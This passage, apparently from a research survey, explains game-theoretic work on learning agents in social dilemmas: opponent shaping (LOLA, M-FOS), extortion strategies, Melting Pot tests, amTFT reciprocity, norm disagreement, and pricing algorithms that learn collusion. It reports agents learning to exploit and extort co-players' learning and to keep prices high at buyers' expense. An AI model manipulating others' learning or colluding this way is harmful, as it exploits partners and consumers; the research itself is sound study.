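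Suppose an agent always defects against a co-player that cooperates in 10 per cent of rounds regardless of what has happened. If the agent starts to cooperate after the co-player has cooperated, it loses 0.096 points a round per unit of probability (0.1 × 0.96), and the ordinary gradient includes only this loss. But the change also makes cooperation more profitable for the co-player, by 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 points. The co-player's next learning step therefore moves it 1.92η further towards cooperation, and each unit of that movement is worth 2 points to the agent. The agent gains 3.84η, or 0.38 at a learning rate of η = 0.1, which is about four times the loss.

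Cooperating after the co-player has defected would have the opposite effect on what the co-player learns, so the agent keeps defecting in that case. Together, the two changes lead towards tit-for-tat. They work only if the co-player is also patient, because below γ = 0.5 even tit-for-tat gives the co-player no reason to cooperate.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points a round with exact gradients and 0.83 with estimated ones. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that these agents played tit-for-tat at 81 and 66 per cent, respectively. They report about 20 per cent for the independent learners, which hardly ever cooperated, so this probability can't be the share of pairs that reached cooperation.

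They also tested whether an agent would benefit from using LOLA. The table gives the score of the agent in each row when the agents learn with exact gradients. A second-order LOLA agent assumes its co-player also uses LOLA.

| Agent | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | 0.54 | 0.83 |

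LOLA does best in both columns. An independent learner also gains from meeting a LOLA agent, getting 0.46 instead of almost nothing, but the LOLA agent gets more.

### What LOLA has to assume

A LOLA agent needs the co-player's exact policy, rewards and learning rule to calculate the co-player's next step. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without access to the co-player's exact policy in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the co-player's policy from its behaviour.

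LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. As a result, LOLA can push agents away from stable solutions that ordinary learning would have kept. *COLA* addresses this by making the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes another fix, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a simpler look-ahead method that has strong convergence guarantees.

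LOLA can lose heavily when it wrongly treats another LOLA agent as an independent learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in chicken, a game in which each driver can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 point and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. Going straight is a good way to teach an independent learner to swerve, and LOLA averaged 0.94 against independent learners. When two LOLA agents played, each tried to make the other swerve, and they averaged −86, so they must have crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

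### A horizon that spans many learning steps

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning. LOLA looks only one update ahead, but most learning takes more than one. Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed Meta-MAPG, which chooses an agent's initial policy by taking into account several later updates by both players. Lu and colleagues report that it could handle only seven such updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They built a simplified version that could handle 100. It learned initial policies close to tit-for-tat, and pairs of these agents averaged 0.83.

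Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's learning as a "meta-game" in which each step is a complete repeated game. The agent sees both players' current policies, chooses its policy for the next game, and receives its return from that game as the step's reward. The co-player then makes its learning update. M-FOS learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need to know the co-player's learning rule.

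This set-up has two discount factors. The factor within a game, γ, is 0.96, as in Foerster and colleagues' experiments. The factor from one game to the next is 0.99, over 100 games. They measure different kinds of patience, and a high γ cannot make up for a low discount factor between games. An independent learner calculates its return as if the co-player's current policy will never change, so it has no incentive to cooperate with a co-player that always defects, however high its γ.

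Suppose, though, that the agent could teach this co-player to cooperate with a policy that loses 0.1 points a round for the first five games and earns 1 point a round in every later game. The agent benefits overall if it values each game at more than about 0.62 times the one before. The agent's γ within a game does not enter this calculation, but the co-player's γ matters indirectly, because a co-player with a low γ would never find that cooperating increases its discounted return.

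A long horizon of the second kind made agents better at exploiting others. The table gives the average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

| M-FOS agent against | M-FOS agent gets | Co-player gets |
|---|---|---|
| An independent learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| A LOLA agent | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first two co-players would have done better to defect in every round, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0. Lu and colleagues describe how the M-FOS agent exploited the independent learner by playing tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switching back and forth between mild exploitation and plain defection. The learner changes its policy in small steps, so it was always adjusting to the agent's previous policy.

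M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, which varies policies at random and keeps the best. Lu and colleagues also trained it with PPO, and their main results report whichever method did better. With PPO, the M-FOS agent got 0.97 and the LOLA agent 0.98, which is practically mutual cooperation. Foerster and colleagues had tried to exploit LOLA only with second-order LOLA, and they suggested that a global search might find a weakness.

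Lu and colleagues got M-FOS agents to cooperate with each other by first training each agent entirely against independent learners and then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents. They introduced this schedule because training two M-FOS agents directly against each other is unstable and depends heavily on how the agents start.

### Extortion in numbers

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection. In this game, a player who wants three times the co-player's gains can cooperate with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and defect after the co-player defects. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

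| Co-player cooperates in | Extorter gets | Co-player gets | Each would get if the extorter played tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| every round | 1.29 | 0.43 | 1 |
| half of the rounds | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| no round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The co-player does best by cooperating in every round, although the extorter takes most of the gains. Each time the co-player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains an average of 1.43 points (2 × 5/7) one round later, so cooperating raises its discounted total if its γ is above 0.7.

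Patience makes mutual cooperation possible, but it also makes a learner easier to extort, because a more patient co-player will accept worse terms. At γ = 0.96, the extorter has to reward cooperation only slightly more than 52 per cent of the time. It then keeps about 1.48 points a round and leaves the co-player about 0.04.

A co-player that understood its position could refuse to cooperate until the extorter offered better terms. An independent learner doesn't do this, because it treats the extorter's policy as fixed and shifts toward whatever scores better against it. Lu and colleagues tested the M-FOS agent against an extreme case of such a learner, a co-player that saw the agent's next policy and played the best reply to it. The M-FOS agent learned a close approximation to Press and Dyson's strategies and averaged 1.29 points a round, the same as the extorter in this example.

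### From extortion to cooperation

If agents with long horizons learn to extort, it is surprising that they ever cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain it in three steps, which they tested with simple policies and exact gradients:

1. An agent that takes an independent learner's updates into account learns to extort it. This happens even if the agent starts out defecting in every situation.
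2. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, they push each other towards cooperation.
3. To get both effects without training the agents in separate stages, a population must contain independent learners as well as learning-aware agents.

Two players using the 5/7 rule do badly together. Even if both cooperate in the first round, each repeats the other's cooperation only 5/7 of the time, so the expected rate of cooperation falls below 5 per cent by round 10. But a player who gives up 1 point to cooperate gets back 1.43 points on average from the other's response. When two learning-aware agents met in these experiments, each took ordinary gradient steps that treated the other's policy as fixed, so both learned to cooperate more.

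By the same arithmetic, this pressure might not be enough by itself. Against a player using the 5/7 rule, cooperating has the higher payoff after any history, including after the other player has defected. Two extorters that train only with each other might therefore unlearn retaliation along with extortion, and then defecting would have the higher payoff again. Training with independent learners as well gives them a reason to keep retaliating, because an agent that cooperates unconditionally can't teach another agent to cooperate.

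Meulemans and colleagues found, over 32 random seeds, that groups mixing learning-aware agents with independent learners learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents could not get out of mutual defection. In such a group, no agent sees another make a series of learning updates, so none can find out that rewarding cooperation changes what others learn. In the mixed group, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because an agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after an independent learner has cooperated.

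Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either, because an agent can teach independent learners faster by departing from it slightly. Agents that started with tit-for-tat did this, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

LOLA has no independent learners in its population, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that it gets the same two effects from its imagined co-player. This co-player learns like an independent learner but starts from the current policy of the real co-player, another LOLA agent. After one or two imagined updates, it still plays much like an extorter, but after 20 it has moved far from the real co-player, and only the incentive to extort is left.

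They checked this by varying how many updates LOLA looked ahead at γ = 0.95, with 64 seeds. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked many steps ahead earned little. The latter earned little because each agent was trying to extort the other, not because they had learned to defect unconditionally. A new independent learner trained against one of these agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms. Looking further ahead made cooperation less likely until Meulemans and colleagues mixed in the ordinary gradient against the actual co-player. Patience about a co-player's learning, like a high γ within a game, therefore helps or harms cooperation depending on whom the agent trains with.

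Exact gradients are available only in simple games, so Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent neural networks. The learning-aware agents remembered 20 successive games of ten rounds each, with γ = 1. The independent learners had γ = 0.99 but remembered only the current game, and updated their policies after each game. Three quarters of a learning-aware agent's co-players were independent learners, and the agent was not told which kind it was facing. In five runs, the learning-aware agents extorted the independent learners and cooperated with each other. When there were no independent learners, the learning-aware agents failed to cooperate.

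The agents also failed to cooperate when Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS update rule on the same networks. Each independent learner averaged over 16 parallel games before updating, so a single action had only a small effect on what it learned. The M-FOS rule doesn't correct for this, and by Meulemans and colleagues' derivation it gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later ones. The update therefore counted everything after the current game at a sixteenth of its value, even though the discount factor γ was set to 1.

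### Learning within a single game

These methods need one group of agents that learn quickly and another that watches them learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent can fill both roles. During a game, a network that remembers all the previous moves can change its behaviour as it works out whom it is playing, without changing its weights. It adapts like a fast independent learner, and other agents can extort it. Training changes its weights more slowly, between games, and can teach it to exploit other agents' quick adaptation.

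Weis and colleagues used the same payoffs in games of 100 rounds. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each consisting of five cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agents received no information about who their co-player was.

They tried two training methods, each with a recurrent network of 128 hidden units. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, with γ = 0.99. The second was a new method, predictive policy improvement, in which the network learns to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds for each action, then shifts its choice towards the action with the higher simulated return. An advantage of 10 points raises the odds of the better action by only about 10 per cent. The network then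 trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

With the mixed pool of co-players, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues ran ten random seeds. They then made two changes, each of which led to mutual defection:

- In one version, the learning agents played only each other.
- In the other, the pool stayed mixed, but each agent learned at the start of the game whether it was facing another learner or a fixed strategy. If it was a fixed strategy, the agent also received its five probabilities.

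The games still lasted 100 rounds, so a shorter horizon can't explain the defection. The second change is more informative because these agents met as many fixed strategies as before, so contact with varied co-players is not enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing a fixed strategy can play the best reply, and it can learn a separate policy for other learners. It never has to work out a co-player's strategy during the game, so another agent has no adaptation to exploit.

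The agents also did not simply copy cooperation from cooperative partners. Few random strategies reward cooperation. By the earlier calculation, at γ = 0.99 defecting is the best reply to almost nine out of ten random strategies that respond only to the learner's last move.

The comparison without fixed strategies is harder to interpret for the predictive method. Its network is normally pre-trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. For this comparison, Weis and colleagues replaced those games with random sequences of moves, so the agents lost both the mixed pool and the useful pre-training. The A2C agents had no such pre-training and also defected, which makes it more likely that losing the mixed pool caused the defection.

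### Testing the three steps

Weis and colleagues also tested the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies and confirmed that it found good replies within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Under the predictive method, the new agent received more reward than its co-player but averaged only about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have received under full mutual cooperation. With A2C, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points.

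Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. With the predictive method, the agents moved each other towards cooperation, both during a game and over the course of training. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first but later returned to defection in some of the five runs. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is the loss of retaliation suggested earlier, which would help explain why A2C agents did cooperate in the mixed pool, where the fixed strategies gave them an incentive to stay responsive.

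The game's fixed length is another problem, because backward induction leads to mutual defection in a game of exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave roughly as if the game had no end. This is plausible, since a network would have to learn to count to 100 to exploit the last round. It also means the cooperation depends partly on the agents' limits, and a more capable network might learn to defect near the end.

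Another weakness is that an agent may cooperate because it wrongly expects to be punished for defecting. According to the equilibrium analysis, once the predictive method has fully converged, the agent's predictions must be right about situations that actually occur, but they can be wrong about actions it never takes. Similarly, some Q-learners kept cooperating because their estimate of the value of defecting was out of date. There is some evidence that the predictive agents' cooperation depends on the co-player's behaviour, since partway through training they mostly defected once they had identified a co-player as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

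### How far the cooperation extends

Weis and colleagues call the cooperation robust. Their evidence for this is that it appears under two training methods and across ten seeds. The co-players were random fixed strategies, a few chosen fixed strategies used for testing, and learners trained in the same way. They report no games between agents from separate training runs, between A2C agents and predictive ones, or between agents and people. (Experiments with held-out partners do exist for richer games.)

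They also do not report training a new extorter against the agents that had finished mixed training. This would be a demanding test, since by their own account these agents learn to cooperate only because others can extort them. If the agents remain easy to extort, they may cooperate with each other but still lose heavily to a newcomer that learns how they adapt. M-FOS exploited LOLA in this way, although LOLA had appeared safe against every method that Foerster and colleagues tried.

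Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, using a network of 128 units. They suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models already adapt to their input and are trained on varied behaviour. But language models are much larger than the network tested, so the result may not extend to them.

In a later version of the Coin Game, two agents using M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, scored about 21 points each, compared with 4 for two independent learners. But an M-FOS agent paired with an independent learner scored 44 while the learner lost 25, so their combined score was less than half that of two M-FOS agents. LOLA's success in the Coin Game has not held up as well. Lu and colleagues left LOLA out of their comparison because other researchers had found that an improved version of it achieved no significant results even when the agents shared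 a common goal.

Meulemans and colleagues used CleanUp-lite, another small two-player version of CleanUp, played on a grid of 20 squares. No apples grow while the river has three or more patches of dirt, and an agent can "zap" the other to freeze it for five steps. Agents trained in a mixed population with Meulemans and colleagues' method earned more together, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the M-FOS rule.

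These results come from five seeds. In the mixed population, Meulemans and colleagues started each independent learner as a copy of a current learning-aware agent, because independent learners trained from scratch would have learned too slowly for the learning-aware agents to shape them. When a learning-aware agent trained only with independent learners, it got them to do more of the cleaning. The independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there was less zapping and the river stayed cleaner.

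## Cooperation with partners not met in training

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far with the co-players they had trained with, or with copies of them. Such a test can't show whether an agent has learned when to cooperate or has only adjusted to particular partners. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated much less when they changed partners after every game, though they still played against only the same nine others.

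### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games for testing agents with co-players they didn't meet in training. Researchers train a population of agents in one of the games by any method. They then switch learning off and put some of these agents into the same game with co-players from a separate background population. The score is the average return of the agents under test only.

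The agents under test may be residents joined by a few strangers, or visitors in a group of strangers. In another test, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The first version of *Melting Pot* had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Many of its background players were trained with special rewards to give them a fixed character. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the protocol and assumes that agents already know the game, so that a poor score reflects the new partners rather than an unfamiliar map.

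An agent can score high without cooperating. In one scenario, a single visitor joins seven players who cooperate unconditionally, and the visitor scores best by exploiting them.

### Selfish and prosocial populations

Leibo and colleagues trained populations with three algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, while prosocial agents shared all rewards during training, so each maximised the group's average. All agents used γ = 0.99 and had a recurrent network, which can remember earlier events.

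Four of the games are social dilemmas of familiar kinds:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and their collections determine how they play when they meet. Mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0.
- The stag hunt works in the same way. Hunting stag pays 4 if the other player does it too and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always pays 2.
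- Clean Up is a seven-player version of the game in which apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.
- In Commons Harvest, sixteen players pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and never once it is bare.

The table gives average returns per episode for OPRE, the only one of the three algorithms designed for games with several agents.

| Game | Players | Selfish | Prosocial |
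|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The trained population | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| | One visitor among seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| | One visitor among seven grim reciprocators | 46.8 | 7.5 |
| | Six residents and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Stag hunt | The trained population | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| | One visitor among seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Clean Up | The trained population | 0.0 | 72.8 |
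| | Four residents and three who never clean | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| | Seven copies of one agent | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Commons Harvest | The trained population | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| | Fourteen residents and two overharvesters | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| | Ten residents and six overharvesters | 16.7 | 10.4 |

With the other two algorithms, the selfish and prosocial versions rank in the same order in every row except the first stag hunt row.

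The selfish agents did badly among themselves. In Commons Harvest they earned about half the average of 30 earned by agents that moved at random. The agents in the Gathering experiments had no memory and so could not retaliate. These agents had memory, and in the prisoner's dilemma they could recognise each other by colour, but they still ended up defecting. A γ of 0.99 may be too low for some of these games. In two Clean Up scenarios, the background players alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and at this γ a reward 250 steps away has 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

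The prosocial agents had learned to cooperate with everyone, since in training every partner had shared its rewards with them. Two defectors in a group of eight cut their average return in the prisoner's dilemma from 22.8 to 6.6. In Clean Up they had also divided the work, some cleaning and others eating, so copies of one specialist could not do both jobs well.

Among the seven cooperators, a selfish visitor earned five times as much as a prosocial one. Payoffs of 4 and 3 are too close to explain this gap, so the likely cause is another rule of the game. After each encounter, the player with the lower payoff drops out for 200 steps, while the winner keeps its tokens and can go straight on to the next player. A defector always wins against a cooperator. When two cooperators meet, they tie, and the one who did not start the encounter drops out.

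The same rule may undermine the test of reciprocity. The grim reciprocators cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everybody. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end of the episode. Yet the selfish agents, which had defected throughout their own training, earned six times as much in this test as the prosocial ones. Retaliation seems to come too late, or fall too much on other players, to make defection unprofitable.

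Across the suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones, although background players usually earned more when prosocial agents joined them. Leibo and colleagues take this to mean that a good agent must vary its selfishness with its partners. They trained each algorithm only once per game, so it is unknown how much these figures would change in a second training run.

Later work tried to raise the scores. *RPM* (2022) stores policies from different stages of training and draws co-players from the store, so that agents practise with partners of varying skill. Its tests use three training runs and cover one scenario from each of six games, a small part of the suite. A public contest in 2023 used four games, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma, and attracted more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi et al., 2024) reports that several entries beat the established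 baselines.

### Tit-for-tat with a ledger

The prosocial agents lacked a way to stop cooperating with defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had already built one, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They designed the reciprocity themselves because self-play had not produced it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, their policy-gradient agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move even in a single round.

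An amTFT agent works as follows:

1. Before the game, self-play produces two pairs of policies. One pair trains on the sum of both players' rewards and learns to cooperate. In the other pair, each policy trains on its own rewards and learns to defect.
2. During the game, the agent compares each of its partner's moves with the move that the cooperative policy would have made. If they differ, it simulates the game from both moves, with cooperation afterwards, and records how much more the partner earns from the actual one. This difference is the partner's debit.
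3. When the accumulated debit passes a threshold, the agent calculates a number of steps k for which defecting would cost the partner more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.
4. The agent defects for k steps, clears the ledger and returns to cooperation.

Because the ledger records value and not moves, a partner that reaches its own coin by an unexpected route incurs no debit.

The Coin Game from the previous section, where stealing a coin earns 1 point and costs the other player 2, shows how long a punishment has to be. Suppose that a new coin appears every 12.5 steps on average. If both players cooperate, each collects half of the coins and earns 0.04 points a step. If both grab everything, gains and losses cancel out and each earns 0. A partner that steals one coin gains 1 point, and each step of punishment costs it 0.04 points. With α = 1.2, k must satisfy

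0.04 × (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) > 1.2.

Without discounting, 31 steps of punishment are enough to deter defection. The punishment must last 36 steps at γ = 0.99 and 46 steps at γ = 0.98, the value Lerer and Peysakhovich used for training in this game. At γ = 0.95, the partner loses only 0.8 points even if the punishment never ends, so no value of k is enough. This kind of reciprocity therefore depends on a patient partner, just as grim trigger does.

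Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in the Coin Game and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the players do best together if neither ever scores. They compared amTFT with other strategies, including a version of grim trigger that defects forever once the partner's move differs from the cooperative policy's. The table shows average points over 1,000 games for each pairing.

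| Game | Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins | Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins | Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Pong | Always cooperate | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Pong | Always defect | −7 | 0 | −19 |
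| Pong | Grim trigger | −7 | 0 | −18 |
| Pong | amTFT | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the partner's better choice. Grim trigger did no better than always defect, even with a copy of itself, because harmless differences between moves set off permanent punishment. In Coins, amTFT lost 16 points to a defector because it gives the defector a new chance after every punishment.

They also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners in Coins. The learners came to exploit an unconditional cooperator but learned to cooperate with amTFT. The experiment failed in Pong because the punishment would have mattered only to a learner that discounted the future very little (a high γ), and the training algorithm was unstable at such values. Perhaps the high γ made the critic's corrections too large, as larger rewards did in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

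An amTFT agent must see its partner's moves and know its partner's rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer dropped both requirements in a successor from the same year, *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. The new agent monitors only its own rewards. It calculates in advance its average reward if both players cooperate and if only it does, sets a threshold between the two, and cooperates as long as its actual average stays above the threshold. One test game was a fishery in which neither player can see what the other catches.

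An agent that judges its partner only by results can mistake bad luck for defection, and it may be slow to react to real defection. Suppose that cooperation earns 1 point a round, being exploited earns 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent uses a plain average over the whole game, a partner can cooperate for 100 rounds and then exploit it for another 100 before the average falls below the threshold.

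### Estimating the co-player's interests

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also sees only its own rewards but tries to estimate its co-player's. The agent learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each of its possible actions. It then adds the action's value to itself to the value it would have received in the co-player's position, which it calculates by exchanging the roles in its own Q-function. A weight w determines how much the second value counts.

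A single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and w = 1, shows the effect:

| Predicted move of the co-player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Defect | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating has the higher value in both rows, as it does for any w above 1/3. The agent is in effect prosocial, but it uses an estimate of the other player's reward instead of the real one. Two such agents cooperate for any γ, so their success provides no evidence about the effect of patience.

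A selfish partner can exploit a cooperative agent. Morri and colleagues paired the cooperative agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent ended up with 0.7 points a round and the PPO learner with 3.7.

The agent therefore has a second, hostile policy, for which it subtracts the co-player's estimated value instead of adding it. It keeps a running total of how much worse off the co-player's moves leave it than the moves its cooperative policy would have made in the same position. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for K steps and then cooperates again. amTFT calculates the length of the punishment from the co-player's gain, but here the designer sets K in advance, so the punishment may be too short to make defecting unprofitable.

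The table shows the two players' combined score per round when a PPO learner faced another PPO learner or the switching agent. Morri and colleagues trained the switching agent either beforehand or during the same games as its partner. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains 2 points and the other loses 2.

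| Game | Highest possible score | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

So a learner that defects against another learner of the same type can learn to cooperate with a partner that punishes. Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the two-player river game. Two PPO learners scored 14 together, while a PPO learner scored 18 with the unconditionally cooperative agent and 16 with the switching agent. The ranges of these scores across the five runs overlap. The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the cooperative one, and a partner frozen by a zap can't clean.

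The PPO learners trained while they played against the new agent, as the learners did with amTFT. Neither experiment shows how the agent would fare with an unfamiliar partner that had already finished training, which Melting Pot tests. Morri and colleagues also tried only PPO learners as outside partners. They say that the method needs no access to the co-player's policy, but their training formula averages over that policy. The agent could presumably use its own predictions instead.

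### Two ideas of a fair outcome

Morri and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. Player 1 got the usual 4 for exploiting the other player, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Player 2 got 9, 7, −2 and −4 for the same outcomes. Two of their agents reached the highest total, 10 points a round, with 3 going to player 1 and 7 to player 2.

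Player 1's designer could reasonably object to this split. If player 1 defects in every third round and player 2 always cooperates, both average 3.33. The total is lower but the shares are equal, and both players still do far better than under mutual defection. Maximising the total and maximising the smaller share are both reasonable definitions of cooperation, but they require different behaviour in this game.

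Suppose now that both players use amTFT and punish any debit. Player 1's designer has chosen equal shares, and player 2's the highest total.

- In round 3, player 1 defects, as the equal arrangement allows. By player 2's standard this is a gain of 1 point (4 instead of 3).
- In round 4, player 2 punishes by defecting. Player 1 is cooperating again, and by its standard player 2 has just gained 2 points (9 instead of 7) without cause.
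- In round 5, player 1 punishes. Player 2 has returned to cooperation and counts this as a new offence.

From here on they take turns punishing each other.

| Outcome | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 7 |
| Player 1 defects in every third round | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The players take turns punishing | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 | −2 |

Each player would have been better off under either arrangement, including the one its designer rejected. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognized this difficulty but left it unsolved. Their guarantees assume that all cooperative policies divide the gains in the same way, and they note that otherwise the players also face a coordination problem.

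*Towards Cooperation in Learning Games* (2020), by Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed learning tit-for-tat for agents that are still learning when they meet. The agents' designers agree on a measure of joint welfare, and each agent learns to maximise it. An agent punishes its co-player when the co-player's behaviour suggests that it is learning something else. This kept agents cooperating in two sequential social dilemmas and deterred exploitation. However, the method relies on a shared measure of welfare, because an agent would mistake an honest co-player with a different measure for a cheat.

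Stastny, Riché and colleagues studied cooperation with partners not met in training in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They point out that the games researchers usually choose have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, whereas many real situations are bargaining problems with several such outcomes. In experiments on bargaining problems, standard methods for producing cooperation, including amTFT, often failed when the two agents followed different norms.

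In the example, the threat of permanent defection can enforce either arrangement at γ = 0.5 and at every higher γ, so greater patience does not determine which one the players adopt. By the folk theorem, raising γ makes more ways of dividing the gains sustainable, which gives the players more arrangements over which they could disagree.

Patience also makes holding out more attractive. Suppose the players are stuck in mutual defection, and each can either accept the other's arrangement now or wait for the other to give in. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile for player 1 only if it takes one round, and for player 2 only if it takes at most four. At γ = 0.99, the limits rise to 15 rounds for player 1 and about 50 for player 2. A patient player loses relatively little from a given delay, while the better share lasts for the rest of the game.

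As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several norms. If its co-player's behaviour fits another norm on its list, the agent adopts that norm instead of punishing. Such agents cooperated significantly more, but their flexibility can be exploited. If player 1 is known to accept the split of 3 and 7, player 2's designer has a reason to build an agent that accepts nothing else. Player 1's designer can guard against this by shortening the list, but that makes a clash with an honest partner more likely again.

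## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In the experiments described so far, cooperation benefited the players and harmed nobody outside the game. Sellers in the same market also face a social dilemma, but their cooperation raises prices for customers. Economists call this collusion, and preventing it is a main purpose of competition law. Algorithms that set prices for rival firms could therefore do harm by learning to cooperate, which is what researchers usually want learning agents to do.

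### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Two of the main studies use the same simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, placed Q-learners in it, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used language models. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both set a price at the same time, and each buyer takes one of the products or neither. If each firm chooses the best price for itself given the other's, both charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The demand formula gives these profits per period with 100 potential buyers:

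| | Firm 2 charges 1.92 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 1.92 | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 1.92 is the cooperative move. A firm whose rival charges 1.92 can do even better by charging 1.66, which earns it 41.2 in one period. Grim trigger, which punishes a deviation with competitive pricing forever, then sustains the monopoly price if γ is at least about 0.4.

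At the competitive price, 94 of the 100 potential buyers buy something, but at the monopoly price only 73 do, and they pay more. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, buyers lose about 39 points a period while the two firms together gain 23, so the firms' cooperation lowers the combined total for buyers and firms by about 16 points.

### Price cuts and punishments

Each of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues set γ at 0.95 and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 pairs of learners for each. They measured collusion by the profit gain:

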